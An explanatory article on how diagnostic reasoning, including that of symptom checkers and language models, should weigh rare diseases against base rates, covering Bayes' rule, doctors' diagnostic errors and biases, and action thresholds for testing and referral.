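# How diagnostic AI should weigh rare or unfamiliar conditions against base rates

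## What does a base rate do to a diagnosis?

A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually in order of likelihood. Doctors make one, often only in their heads, then narrow it by asking questions, examining the patient and ordering tests. Apps and websites called symptom checkers now ask members of the public about their symptoms and list possible causes. General-purpose chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, also produce these lists.

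A list of possible diagnoses can leave out a rare disease (in Europe, one that affects no more than 1 person in 2,000) because common ones are more likely, so a patient who has the rare disease goes undiagnosed. It can also include a rare disease that the evidence does not support, so someone with a harmless complaint goes through weeks of worry and testing. Tuning a program to name rare diseases more or less often only trades one error for the other. To do better, a system has to estimate how probable the disease is in this patient, which depends on how common the disease is and how strongly the findings point to it.

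The base rate is how common a condition is in a stated group of people, before anyone looks at the individual. The pre-test probability, or prior, is the probability that a patient has the disease before a particular finding is considered, and the post-test probability, or posterior, is the probability afterwards. "Test" here means any finding, including a symptom, an answer to a question or a blood result. At the start of a consultation, the base rate usually serves as the prior. Doctors seldom look it up, so *Diagnostic reasoning in internal medicine* describes the pre-test probability as either the disease's prevalence or the clinician's belief about its prevalence.

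The strength of a finding is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the finding occurs in people with the disease as in people without it. A finding with a ratio of 1 does not help tell the two groups apart.

### Bayes' rule in odds and in people

Bayes' rule combines the two quantities. It is simplest in odds, which compare the number of people who have a disease with the number who do not:

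post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

A hypothetical disease affects 1 person in 10,000. A certain rash occurs in 90% of people who have the disease and 1% of people who don't, so the likelihood ratio is 90. The pre-test odds are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 90 gives odds of 90 to 9,999, which is a probability of 90 / (90 + 9,999), or about 0.9%. Although the rash makes the disease roughly 90 times more likely, a patient with the rash is still very unlikely to have it.

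Now suppose the patient also has a tremor, which is as strong a sign as the rash and independent of it. Multiplying the odds by 90 again gives 8,100 to 9,999, or a probability of about 45%.

Many people find this easier to believe when they can count heads. Imagine a million people:

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Share who have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
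| People with the rash | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| People with the rash and the tremor | 81 | 100 | 45% |

The figure is low because of the second row. Only 1% of healthy people have the rash, but there are so many healthy people that, among those with the rash, they outnumber the sick by more than a hundred to one. If a program raised an alert for every rash, 90 of its 10,089 alerts would be right. That share, about 0.9%, is the alert's positive predictive value. People can easily confuse it with the 90% of patients who have the rash, and so overestimate the probability of disease a hundredfold.

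Base rates matter even when the disease is a familiar one. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* gives the example of a mammogram that detects 90% of breast cancers and gives a false alarm in 9% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, a woman who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having it.

Whether counts of people or odds work better depends on the problem. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 medical and psychology students the same kind of problem in both forms. After one positive test, 36.2% found the right answer from counts and 21.6% from odds. After two positive tests, 4.9% found it from counts and 10.6% from odds. Most students failed in either form, but the reversal makes sense because a further finding requires one more multiplication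 with odds, whereas with counts the student has to work out a new pair of groups.

That extra multiplication is valid only if the findings are independent, meaning that the tremor is equally common with or without the rash, both among people who have the disease and among people who don't. Real findings often aren't independent because they share a cause. Suppose a harmless condition produces both the rash and the tremor, so that half of the healthy people with the rash also have the tremor. The last row of the table then contains 81 sick people and about 5,000 healthy ones, and the probability of disease is 1.6% instead of 45%. A program that counts five versions of the same complaint as five separate pieces of evidence can end up diagnosing almost any rare disease.

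Base rates also affect how diseases rank against each other on the list. Suppose a common condition affects 1 person in 100 and causes the rash in only 2% of cases. In the imaginary million, 200 people have the common condition and the rash, against 90 with the rare disease. Ranking by fit alone would put the rare disease first because the rash is far more typical of it, even though an untypical case of the common condition is more than twice as likely.

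Whether a 0.9% probability justifies mentioning the condition or testing for it depends on the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm.

### Choosing the group

A base rate belongs to a group, and the choice of group can matter more than any single finding. If the patient with the rash comes from a specialist clinic where 1 patient in 100 has the disease, rather than from the general population, the pre-test odds are 1 to 99. The rash raises them to 90 to 99, a probability of about 48%. This is about fifty times higher than the probability for a patient from the general population, even though the rash has the same likelihood ratio in both cases.

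However, a finding that was used to select a group of patients should not also be used to update that group's base rate. If family doctors referred patients to the specialist clinic because of the rash, the clinic's 1% base rate already reflects it. The rash alone raises the probability for a member of the public from 1 in 10,000 to 0.9%, which is nearly the clinic's base rate. Counting the rash again would raise the estimate to 48%, when the true probability is about 1%.

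The likelihood ratio may also change in the clinic, because many of the other patients there have diseases that resemble the one in question. If 10% of the other patients have the rash, instead of 1%, the likelihood ratio drops from 90 to 9 and the post-test probability from 48% to about 8%.

The right base rate is the one for people in this setting who resemble the patient in characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. Age alone can change it greatly. Thygesen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and demographics of 331 rare diseases and associated COVID-19-related mortality*, searched the health records of 58 million people in England. Their counts for polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory condition that causes muscle pain and stiffness, work out at about 1 in 57 people aged 70 or over and about 1 in 7,300 people aged 30 to 49. (The condition is too common overall to meet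 the UK definition of rare.) Moyamoya disease, a narrowing of arteries in the brain, appears in the records of about 52 per million Black people in England and fewer than 10 per million White people. Among the 219 diseases with at least 100 patients, Thygesen and colleagues found a significant difference between the sexes for 111.

A disease that is rare in one place can be common in another. Dengue, Zika and Ebola are rare in Europe but frequent or even epidemic elsewhere, according to *Assessing rare diseases prevalence using literature quantification*. The prior for dengue should therefore be higher for a traveller with a fever who has just returned from an outbreak than for a neighbour with the same fever who stayed at home. Base rates also vary with season, as for influenza and hay fever, and with exposure, as for lung diseases in people who once worked with asbestos. A program that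 doesn't collect a patient's travel and work history may use the base rate for the wrong group.

The narrowest group isn't always the best source of a base rate, because it contains few people, and for rare diseases even the broad figures are shaky. Orphanet, the European reference database for rare diseases, had no prevalence figure for 186 of the 331 diseases that Thygesen and colleagues studied. For the other 145, the study's figure for England fell within Orphanet's range in 86 cases. Some of the rest were far outside it. For example, chronic actinic dermatitis, a skin disease triggered by light, was estimated at 2 per million in England, against 100 to 500 per million in Orphanet. For 63 of the 145 diseases, Orphanet named only an expert, or itself, as the source. Health records have faults too, since one mistaken code is enough to count someone as a patient, and people without a diagnosis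 do not appear at all.

The calculation should therefore give a range. If the invented disease might affect between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 people, a patient with the rash has between a 0.09% and an 8% chance of having it. The data would support "under one in ten, and quite possibly far less", but not a figure as precise as 0.9%.

### How many people have a rare disease

It is not unusual to have a rare disease, even though each one is improbable. In the most recent estimate, *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet*, Malherbe, Odendaal and colleagues (2026) added up the prevalence of 3,728 diseases and arrived at 4.8% of the population, with a range of 3.7% to 5.9%. Worldwide, that would be about 394 million people.

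The method comes from *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019), which estimated that 3.5% to 5.9% of people have a rare disease. Both sums leave out rare cancers, infections and poisonings, along with the many diseases that have no usable figure, so the true share is probably higher. But nobody counted these patients, and the South African estimate relies heavily on European and worldwide figures of the uneven quality just described. Malherbe and colleagues call their result a "potential" burden under ideal care. An older claim that 6% to 8% of people have a rare disease still circulates, but Nguengang Wakap and colleagues traced it to American publications that gave no supporting analysis.

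Thygesen and colleagues found a much lower number in English health records, where 1.5% of people had a diagnosis of at least one of the 331 diseases studied. The two results are compatible, because the English study covered fewer than a tenth as many diseases and counted only people whom a doctor had already diagnosed.

The total also depends on how the law defines a rare disease. The European limit equals 50 people in 100,000. The United States set its limit in 1983 at fewer than 200,000 patients nationwide, which was then about 86 in 100,000. A disease that affected 70 people in 100,000 would have been rare under the American limit but not the European one, though a patient's odds of having it would have been the same.

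The chance that a new patient's complaint comes from an undiscovered rare disease is not 4.8%, because many people with rare diseases already know what they have, and they also get common illnesses. But small probabilities still add up in diagnosis. If 200 rare diseases could each explain a set of symptoms with a probability of 1 in 2,000, together they would account for 10%. A system could correctly rank every one of them below the common explanations and still be wrong to conclude that the cause must be common. An unidentified rare disease can be a more likely answer than any specific one.

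Patients are also spread very unevenly across diseases. In the data of Malherbe and colleagues, 404 diseases, or 11% of the total, account for 98% of patients, while 3,135 diseases that each affect no more than one person in a million account for less than 1%. A program that handled only those 404 diseases well would serve nearly all the patients in the estimate. It would still score poorly on a test set with one case per disease, because most of the cases would be of conditions that hardly anyone has.

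### How programs arrive at a list

Different kinds of diagnostic software account for base rates in different ways. A rule-based symptom checker follows rules that its makers wrote by hand. For example, if a patient reports chest pain, the checker asks whether it spreads to the arm, and if it does, adds a heart attack to the list of possible diagnoses. Such a checker accounts for how common each disease is only through its makers' choices about which conditions to include and in what order.

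A probabilistic program stores a base rate for each disease and how often each finding occurs in it. It applies Bayes' rule across all the diseases and sorts the results. If a number is wrong, the program's makers can find it and change it. Specialist tools for rare diseases, such as Exomiser, start from the patient's features in a standard medical vocabulary and rank diseases by how well they match. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares such tools with language models, which can read the doctor's notes directly. The language models had to list up to 20 candidate diagnoses for each case.

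A language model generates its list of diagnoses a fragment of a word at a time, based on the prompt and on patterns in the text it learned from. It has no table of base rates to inspect. Any sense it has of how common a disease is comes from that text, and the prompt can shift it. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, gave 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology* to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and asked for three possible diagnoses each time. The right answer was among the three in 64.9% of cases when the prompt gave no setting, 70.2% when it explained that these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases are more likely, and 59.9% when it placed the same patients in a primary care clinic. In one case, the correct answer was a glomus tumour of the breast, a rare growth. It headed the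 list when the prompt gave no setting, but with the clinic prompt the model listed angiolipoma, fibroadenoma and breast cancer instead.

That move towards common diseases would have been sensible in a real clinic. It reduced accuracy here because the clinic was fictitious and the cases came from a quiz that favours rare diseases. The model changed its answers in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but nobody asked it for probabilities, so the experiment cannot show whether it changed them by the right amount.

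## What do doctors get wrong about rare and common diseases?

Doctors sometimes miss a disease or diagnose one the patient doesn't have. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), an American expert report, counts both as diagnostic errors, which it defines as failures to establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem or to communicate that explanation to the patient. It conservatively estimates that 5% of American adults who seek outpatient care each year experience such an error. Autopsy studies suggest that diagnostic errors contribute to about 10% of deaths. More recently, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found errors in the care of 52 of 347 hospital patients (15%).

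### Which missed diseases do the most harm

Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, estimated that 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled because a doctor missed a dangerous disease or recognised it too late. For each of 15 diseases, the researchers multiplied the number of new cases by the share that doctors miss and by the share of missed cases that end in serious harm, then scaled up the total to cover all dangerous diseases. They give a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000, and a stricter way of counting hospital cases lowers the estimate to 549,000. It is uncertain how many of these people a prompt diagnosis would have saved.

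| Disease | New US cases a year | Missed or diagnosed late | Resulting deaths and permanent disabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 952,000 | 17.5% | 94,000 |
| Sepsis | 1,345,000 | 9.9% | 79,000 |
| Pneumonia | 1,469,000 | 9.5% | 68,000 |
| Blood clots in the veins or lungs | 320,000 | 20.4% | 35,000 |
| Lung cancer | 224,000 | 22.5% | 32,000 |
| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 1.5% | 10,000 |
| Spinal abscess | 14,000 | 62.1% | 5,000 |

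The top five diseases in the table account for 39% of the serious harm, and none of them is rare. Doctors miss most cases of spinal abscess, a pocket of infection near the spinal cord, but it is so uncommon that missed strokes do almost twenty times as much harm. A program that only helped doctors spot rare diseases would not prevent most of this harm.

Doctors can miss a disease even when it is common. Sepsis and heart attacks are about equally common, yet doctors miss sepsis more than six times as often. Stroke is common in the population as a whole but unlikely in someone whose only complaint is dizziness, so a doctor seeing such a patient has to judge how likely stroke is given that symptom alone.

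Newman-Toker and colleagues left out the harm from unnecessary tests and treatment, so we can't tell from their figures whether missing a disease or wrongly suspecting one does more harm overall.

### How long people with rare diseases wait

Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, surveyed 6,507 Europeans who had a rare disease or were close relatives of someone who did. The average time from first symptoms to diagnosis was 4.7 years. A minority of very long waits pulled that average up, and the median was about nine months. A quarter of the patients waited roughly five years or more. Most of the average wait came after the patient first saw a doctor.

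In the same survey, 73% reported at least one misdiagnosis. That figure includes patients whose doctors neglected their symptoms, didn't take them seriously or attributed them to psychological causes, as well as patients who were diagnosed with the wrong disease.

Most respondents came through patient organisations and social media, which may have favoured people with bad experiences. The survey also left out everyone still waiting for a diagnosis. However, *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region*, which covered 7,909 patients in southern Italy, found a similar pattern. Those patients waited an average of 3.4 years, and 46% waited more than a year, compared with 48% who waited at least a year in the European survey.

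The averages combine diseases with very different diagnostic delays. In *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases*, Batista, Valente and colleagues (2026) collected delays from 23 studies. The average was 1.2 years for Gaucher disease, in which fatty substances build up in the organs, and 23 years for hereditary angioedema, which causes attacks of swelling. It was 25.7 years for hereditary haemorrhagic telangiectasia, a blood vessel disorder best known for causing nosebleeds.

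Faye and colleagues found no significant difference in time to diagnosis between diseases that affect more than 1 person in 100,000 and diseases that affect fewer. If low base rates were the main cause of delay, the rarest diseases should take longest to diagnose, though a family doctor may never have seen a case of either kind. The age at which symptoms began made a bigger difference. People whose symptoms began between the ages of 10 and 19 waited 10.4 years on average, compared with 0.6 years for people whose symptoms began at 50 or later, though the older group also had fewer years in which to wait.

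Some of the delay in diagnosing rare diseases has little to do with reasoning. *Diagnostic Process in Rare Diseases*, a study of 1,216 Spanish patients, found that, of the waiting times it examined, waiting more than six months for a referral to a specialist contributed most to the delay. A better list of possible diagnoses might prompt an earlier referral, but it would not shorten the queue.

### Seeing disease that isn't there

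In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. Only 11 gave the right answer, 2%. The most common answer was 95%.

For each person who has the disease, about 50 healthy people test positive. The answer of 95% is instead the share of healthy people who test negative. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that when another team repeated the question in 2014, 14 of 61 doctors, hospital staff and students got it right. Laypeople also struggle. In a meta-analysis that Schulz and colleagues cite, 76% of participants, including clinicians, failed to work out a test's positive predictive value.

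A doctor might fail a puzzle about an unnamed disease and still judge real patients well. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested 553 American primary care practitioners, most of them doctors, on four everyday cases. The practitioners estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel worked out the correct ranges from published research.

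| Case | Median estimate before the test | Correct range | Median estimate after a positive result | Correct range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker aged 35 with cough and fever: pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Woman aged 45 with no symptoms: breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Woman aged 43 with unusual chest pain: poor blood supply to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
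| Man aged 65 with smelly urine but no pain: urinary infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

Every median was too high. The practitioners also answered a version of the Harvard question, and their median answer was again 95%.

Morgan and colleagues then worked backwards from each pair of estimates to the likelihood ratio that the practitioner must have applied. For a positive mammogram, the median was 44, against a true value between 13 and 33. That overstates the evidence, but the practitioners' prior caused more of the error. A correct likelihood ratio applied to their 5% prior still gives a probability between 41% and 63%, whereas their inflated ratio applied to a correct prior of 0.25% gives only 10%. In the heart case, practitioners overstated the evidence much more, treating a positive exercise test as if its likelihood ratio were 21, when the true value is between 2.0 and 2.7. After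 a clear mammogram, the typical practitioner did not lower the estimate at all.

These overestimates would affect treatment. After a positive urine culture, 71% of practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics to the man, who most likely had harmless bacteria. In the pneumonia case, 72.5% would have prescribed them even after a negative X-ray. That may be more reasonable than the estimates suggest, because a doctor can think antibiotics are worthwhile at a moderate probability of pneumonia and then overstate the probability to match the decision. One respondent told the researchers that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". About half of the respondents were still in training, and many worked in academic hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker.

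None of the four cases involved a rare disease, and even the disease in the Harvard question is twice as common as the European definition of rare allows. The survey is therefore strong evidence that practitioners overestimate the probability of a disease they are asked about, but only indirect evidence about rare diseases, because a doctor has to think of a rare disease before overestimating its probability.

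A clinician who believes a false positive result may also miss the condition that is really causing the symptoms, according to AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality.

### Three biases and the experiments behind them

Availability bias is the tendency to think a disease more likely because an example comes easily to mind. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) describes an experiment in which 18 trainee doctors first judged whether a suggested diagnosis fitted a case, then diagnosed new cases that looked similar but had other causes. They got 39% of the new cases right, compared with 55% when they had not seen a similar case first. Reading a Wikipedia article about a disease had a similar effect on another 19 trainees, whose accuracy on cases that resembled the disease but had other causes fell from 70% to 56%.

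Availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, can make doctors overestimate or underestimate the probability of a rare disease. A doctor who diagnosed one last month may suspect it too often, while a colleague who has never seen a case may not think of it.

Anchoring means giving too much weight to a first impression. Premature closure means ending the search as soon as one diagnosis seems good enough. In an experiment relevant to both, researchers gave 72 trainees real cases, some with added details that suggested a wrong diagnosis. For example, they made a case of stomach cancer look like an ulcer by adding that the patient smoked, took anti-inflammatory painkillers and had a father who had had a stomach ulcer. The trainees correctly diagnosed 54% of the original cases, 44% of those with the misleading details at the end of the text,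 and 39% of those with the details at the beginning.

Anchoring would explain why the same details lowered the trainees' accuracy more when they read them first. Premature closure would also explain it, if some trainees settled on an ulcer early and paid little attention to the rest. Accuracy scores alone can't distinguish the two. The details were still relevant evidence, since painkillers of this kind do cause ulcers. The trainees were right to consider an ulcer, but they should have given more weight to the signs of cancer.

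### Bias or missing knowledge?

Researchers disagree about whether most diagnostic errors come from such biases or from gaps in doctors' knowledge. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* repeats a much-quoted finding by Graber and colleagues that cognitive factors contributed to 74% of diagnostic errors. Supporters of the bias explanation can cite this figure, but cognitive factors include faulty perception and failed rules of thumb as well as biases. Hindsight also distorts reviews of past errors. Once a reviewer knows that the patient had cancer, almost any doctor who diagnosed an ulcer will seem to have settled on a diagnosis too early.

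Experiments avoid that problem because the researchers decide who sees the misleading information. In two of the studies that Schmidt and colleagues describe, the researchers changed only the patient's manner. Trainees were about 10 percentage points less accurate when the patient was aggressive, distrustful or otherwise difficult than when the same patient behaved neutrally, and a lack of knowledge cannot explain that difference.

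Yet the same experiments suggest that knowledge matters more than bias. Across the five studies, trainees got between 30% and 49% of cases wrong when the researchers planted nothing to mislead them. The biasing material added between 10 and 16 percentage points. These were junior doctors working on cases chosen for an experiment, so the proportions may not hold in a clinic, but bias alone leaves most of their mistakes unexplained.

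Morgan and colleagues link the overestimates in their survey to biases, including neglect of base rates, but the survey could also be evidence of missing knowledge. Doctors may not know a base rate until they look it up, and Morgan and colleagues suggest that estimates for the heart case were more accurate than the rest because doctors have calculators for that condition. Missing knowledge is an even stronger explanation for rare diseases, since nobody can remember thousands of conditions, and Batista and colleagues list limited awareness among professionals as a cause of delay.

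The best design for a diagnostic assistant depends on which side of this dispute is right. If bias is the main problem, the assistant should list possible diagnoses before the doctor shares a suspected one, then ask which findings the favoured diagnosis fails to explain. It would also need to avoid being misled in the same way as doctors, which ChatGPT did not always manage when Schmidt and colleagues gave it the trainees' cases. If knowledge is the main problem, the assistant should supply the names of diseases, their base rates and the likelihood ratios of the findings, because a reminder to "consider alternatives" is little use to a doctor who has never heard of the correct diagnosis.

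### Horses and zebras

Medical students learn that when they hear hoofbeats, they should think of horses, not zebras. For a first visit with ordinary symptoms, this is a simple version of Bayes' rule, since most people with a cough and a fever have a common illness.

The maxim delays diagnosis when doctors keep applying it after the evidence has changed. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 patients with a certain complaint has a rare disease, and the rest have a common one. A treatment works for 90% of patients with the common disease and 10% of patients with the rare one. If it fails, the likelihood ratio for the rare disease is 9, and its probability rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. If a second, independent treatment with the same success rates also fails, the probability reaches 7.5%. A new doctor who doesn't know about the failed treatments will start again at 0.1%. In the survey by Faye and colleagues,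 22% of patients had consulted at least eight health professionals, and those patients had waited an average of 9.6 years. Long waits also lead to more consultations, so causation runs in both directions, but a record of failed treatments would help each new doctor start from the right prior.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *RareLens* that much of the delay starts earlier, at the first visit, when doctors often don't consider a rare disease. Patients then follow a path designed for common conditions, and nobody orders the test that would reveal the real cause. The maxim encourages this if a doctor takes it to mean that rare diseases need no thought at all. Each rare disease is improbable, but the probability that a patient has one of them may not be low.

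The maxim also doesn't help when the patient has no disease, as in Morgan's urine case, where even the common infection was the wrong answer. And it ranks diseases only by how likely they are, not by what happens if the doctor is wrong. A spinal abscess is a far less likely cause of back pain than a strained muscle, but Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that 37% of all patients with a spinal abscess die or become permanently disabled because the diagnosis was late or missed.

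## When is an unlikely disease worth mentioning or testing for?

A doctor who sees a patient with back pain can consider a spinal abscess, ask about symptoms such as fever, mention the abscess to the patient, or order a scan. If the patient only has a strained muscle, considering the abscess wastes a moment, while the scan wastes hours and money. An abscess can therefore be likely enough to justify asking about fever but too unlikely to justify a scan.

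An act's action threshold is the probability of disease above which the act does more good than harm. Doctors first used the idea for treatment decisions, but it fits any act that helps people who have a disease and has some downside for people who don't. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends it to referrals and to telling a patient about an untreatable disease. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* extends it to the whole process of diagnosis in primary care.

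### Calculating the threshold

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p. If the disease is present, acting brings a net benefit B compared with doing nothing. If it is absent, acting does a net harm C. The average gain from acting is

p × B − (1 − p) × C

At the threshold, p*, the benefit and the harm cancel out and the gain is zero. Solving for p gives

p* = C / (C + B)

Only the ratio of B to C matters, so they can be measured in any unit as long as it is the same for both. If B is 99 times C, the threshold is 1%.

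*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines B as the difference treatment makes to someone who has the disease, and C as the harm treatment does to someone who doesn't. A terrible disease can therefore have a small B if treatment does little for it.

The patient with the rash in the earlier example had a 0.9% chance of a rare disease. Suppose that finding the disease does 500 units of good, an unnecessary blood test does 1 unit of harm and an unnecessary biopsy does 20. Of 10,000 such patients, 90 have the disease.

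| | Blood test | Biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1/501, or 0.2% | 20/520, or 3.8% |
| Total benefit to the 90 patients with the disease | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Total harm to the 9,910 patients without it | 9,910 | 198,200 |

The blood test is worth doing but the biopsy is not, even though the probability of disease is the same. The biopsy would become worthwhile if a positive blood test raised that probability above 3.8%, which would take a likelihood ratio of at least 4.4.

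### A threshold for each act

The same formula gives very different thresholds for the four acts. The costs below are invented, and B is 500 throughout.

| Act | Harm if the disease is absent | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the disease in mind | 0.01 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Ask one question about it | 0.1 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Order a blood test | 1 | 1 in 500 |
| Name it to the patient | 2 | 1 in 250 |
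| Order a biopsy | 20 | 1 in 26 |

Treating B as constant makes the less burdensome acts look more worthwhile than they are, since a question only helps if the answer leads to further action. Naming a disease can still need a higher probability than testing for it, because the word "cancer" may cause weeks of worry, while a doctor can add a test to a blood sample without listing every disease it might reveal.

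A program can easily evaluate thousands of diseases, which no doctor can do. But the harm from listing a rare one as a possible cause depends on who reads the list. To a doctor, it is a reminder to check for the disease, but a patient may mistake it for a diagnosis.

NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, sets different thresholds for different actions in *Suspected cancer*, last updated in April 2026. It generally recommends an urgent referral when a patient's symptoms carry at least a 3% risk of cancer. It doesn't apply that threshold to tests that family doctors can easily order, such as blood tests and chest X-rays, and it accepts a lower, unspecified risk for children. The guideline also covers people whose risk is too low for a referral. Doctors can tell them which symptoms to look out for and when to come back, which takes little effort. NICE asks doctors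 to discuss possible diagnoses in as much detail as the patient wants.

By the formula, a 3% threshold is right if a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. NICE's committee chose 3% by consensus rather than by the formula, after weighing the financial cost and clinical drawbacks of more referrals. It was a pragmatic limit for many kinds of cancer at once.

### Test, treat or do neither

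A test is only worth doing if its result could change what the doctor does next. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities of disease between which testing is worthwhile. Below the "testing" threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat, because the harm of the test and of treating false positives outweighs the benefit of treating the few cases found. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because too many of the negative results would be wrong.

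Take a treatment with a benefit of 100 for the sick and a harm of 10 for the healthy. With no test available, the treatment threshold is 10/110, or 9.1%. Now add a test that costs 1 unit, detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. Testing beats doing nothing when

p × 0.9 × 100 − (1 − p) × 0.05 × 10 − 1 > 0

which is true above 1.7%. Compared with treating everyone, testing spares 95% of healthy people the treatment but also withholds it from 10% of sick people. It is the better choice when

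(1 − p) × 0.95 × 10 − p × 0.1 × 100 − 1 > 0

which is true below 43.6%. At a probability of 1% the doctor should do neither, at 10% test, and at 60% treat. A more harmful test would narrow the range from both ends.

The model does not require certainty before treatment. Kassirer likewise argued in 1989 that doctors cannot reach certainty however many tests they do, and that they should aim only to reduce uncertainty enough to choose the best treatment (quoted in *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*).

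### Diseases too dangerous to miss

A can't-miss diagnosis is a disease with a very large B, which lowers the threshold for testing but doesn't eliminate it. If finding the rare disease were worth 5,000 units instead of 500, the threshold for the biopsy would fall from 3.8% to 0.4%.

Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, is a good example because researchers have calculated a testing threshold for it. Emergency doctors test for it often because it can kill and it causes common symptoms such as chest pain and breathlessness. They usually start with a blood test called D-dimer, which gives many false positives. A positive result leads to a CT scan, which involves radiation and an injected dye that can damage the kidneys. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) gives a testing threshold of 1.8%, calculated by Pauker and Kassirer's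 method. Below that probability, even the blood test does more harm than good because of the scans that follow it.

The PERC rule is a checklist of eight items, including an age under 50, a pulse below 100 and no recent surgery. In the study that introduced it, 1.4% of low-risk patients who met all eight had a clot, which is just below the threshold. In two European studies, the figures were 5.4% and 6.7%. Clots were more common among the patients tested in Europe, and those studies also included patients who were not low-risk. A checklist that is safe for one group may therefore be unsafe for another.

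Freund and colleagues also cite an estimate that testing 10,000 people who met all eight criteria would find 30 clots that doctors would otherwise have missed and cause 73 adverse events, 36 of them fatal. On those figures, testing would kill more people than it saved even if all 30 clots would have been fatal. The estimate of deaths is very uncertain, with a range of 4 to 69, but it is still a strong reason not to test everyone for a disease just because the disease is dangerous.

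For most can't-miss diseases, the large benefit of catching the disease matters most when deciding whether to take quick, low-risk steps. It is nearly always worth asking a patient with back pain about fever or leg weakness, and the answers can show whether a scan is justified.

### When unlikely diseases add up

Suppose a patient has a 0.1% chance of each of twenty rare diseases and can have at most one of them. A single specialist can check for all twenty. The visit is a net loss of 5 units if the patient has none of them and a net gain of 500 if the specialist finds one, so the threshold for a referral is 5/505, or about 1%. Each disease is well below that threshold, but their combined probability is 2%, so the referral is worthwhile. A program that compared each disease with the threshold separately would not recommend it.

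NICE applies this reasoning to symptoms that could come from many cancers. Unexplained weight loss may be a sign of cancer of the bowel, lung, pancreas or several other organs. Each of these cancers may be unlikely, but their combined risk is at least 3% in people aged 60 or over who have lost more than 5% of their weight within six months. Since April 2026, NICE has recommended that doctors offer these patients urgent tests or a referral. The evidence is limited because the 3% figure comes from one study.

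The argument holds only if a single action covers all the diseases. If each of the twenty needed its own biopsy, their combined probability would not justify any of the biopsies. The specialist must also be able to help. If only five of the diseases are treatable, and diagnosing the rest would serve no other purpose, the relevant probability is 0.5% and the referral is no longer worthwhile. Errors in the estimates can also add up. A program that overestimated the probability of every rare disease threefold would calculate a total of 2% when the true figure was about 0.7%.

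### Who sets the prices?

B and C are hard to estimate. Doctors have no agreed way to decide how many unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* finds no consensus on how to set a treatment threshold even for that deadly brain infection, and the right threshold depends on how ill the patient is. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors seldom use the model, partly because its thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones they act on. Some of that gap comes from misusing the model. After a first blood clot, for example, doctors need to judge how likely another clot is, which calls for a different threshold from the one for an uncertain diagnosis.

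However, doctors who refuse to put numbers on these harms still weigh them implicitly. A doctor who orders the blood test at 0.9% is acting as if a missed case were at least 110 times as bad as an unnecessary test. A rough estimate is often enough, since the blood test is the right choice whether B is 200 or 5,000.

Software also weighs missed diseases against unnecessary care, even if nobody chose the weights. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked language models how likely patients in written cases were to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what each patient should do. They used the two sets of answers to work out how much worse each model treated a missed emergency than an unnecessary trip to hospital. The ratio varied widely between models and changed with how much reasoning a model did before answering. All the models were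 good at ranking the cases by urgency, which suggests that much of the difference in their advice came from how they weighed the two errors.

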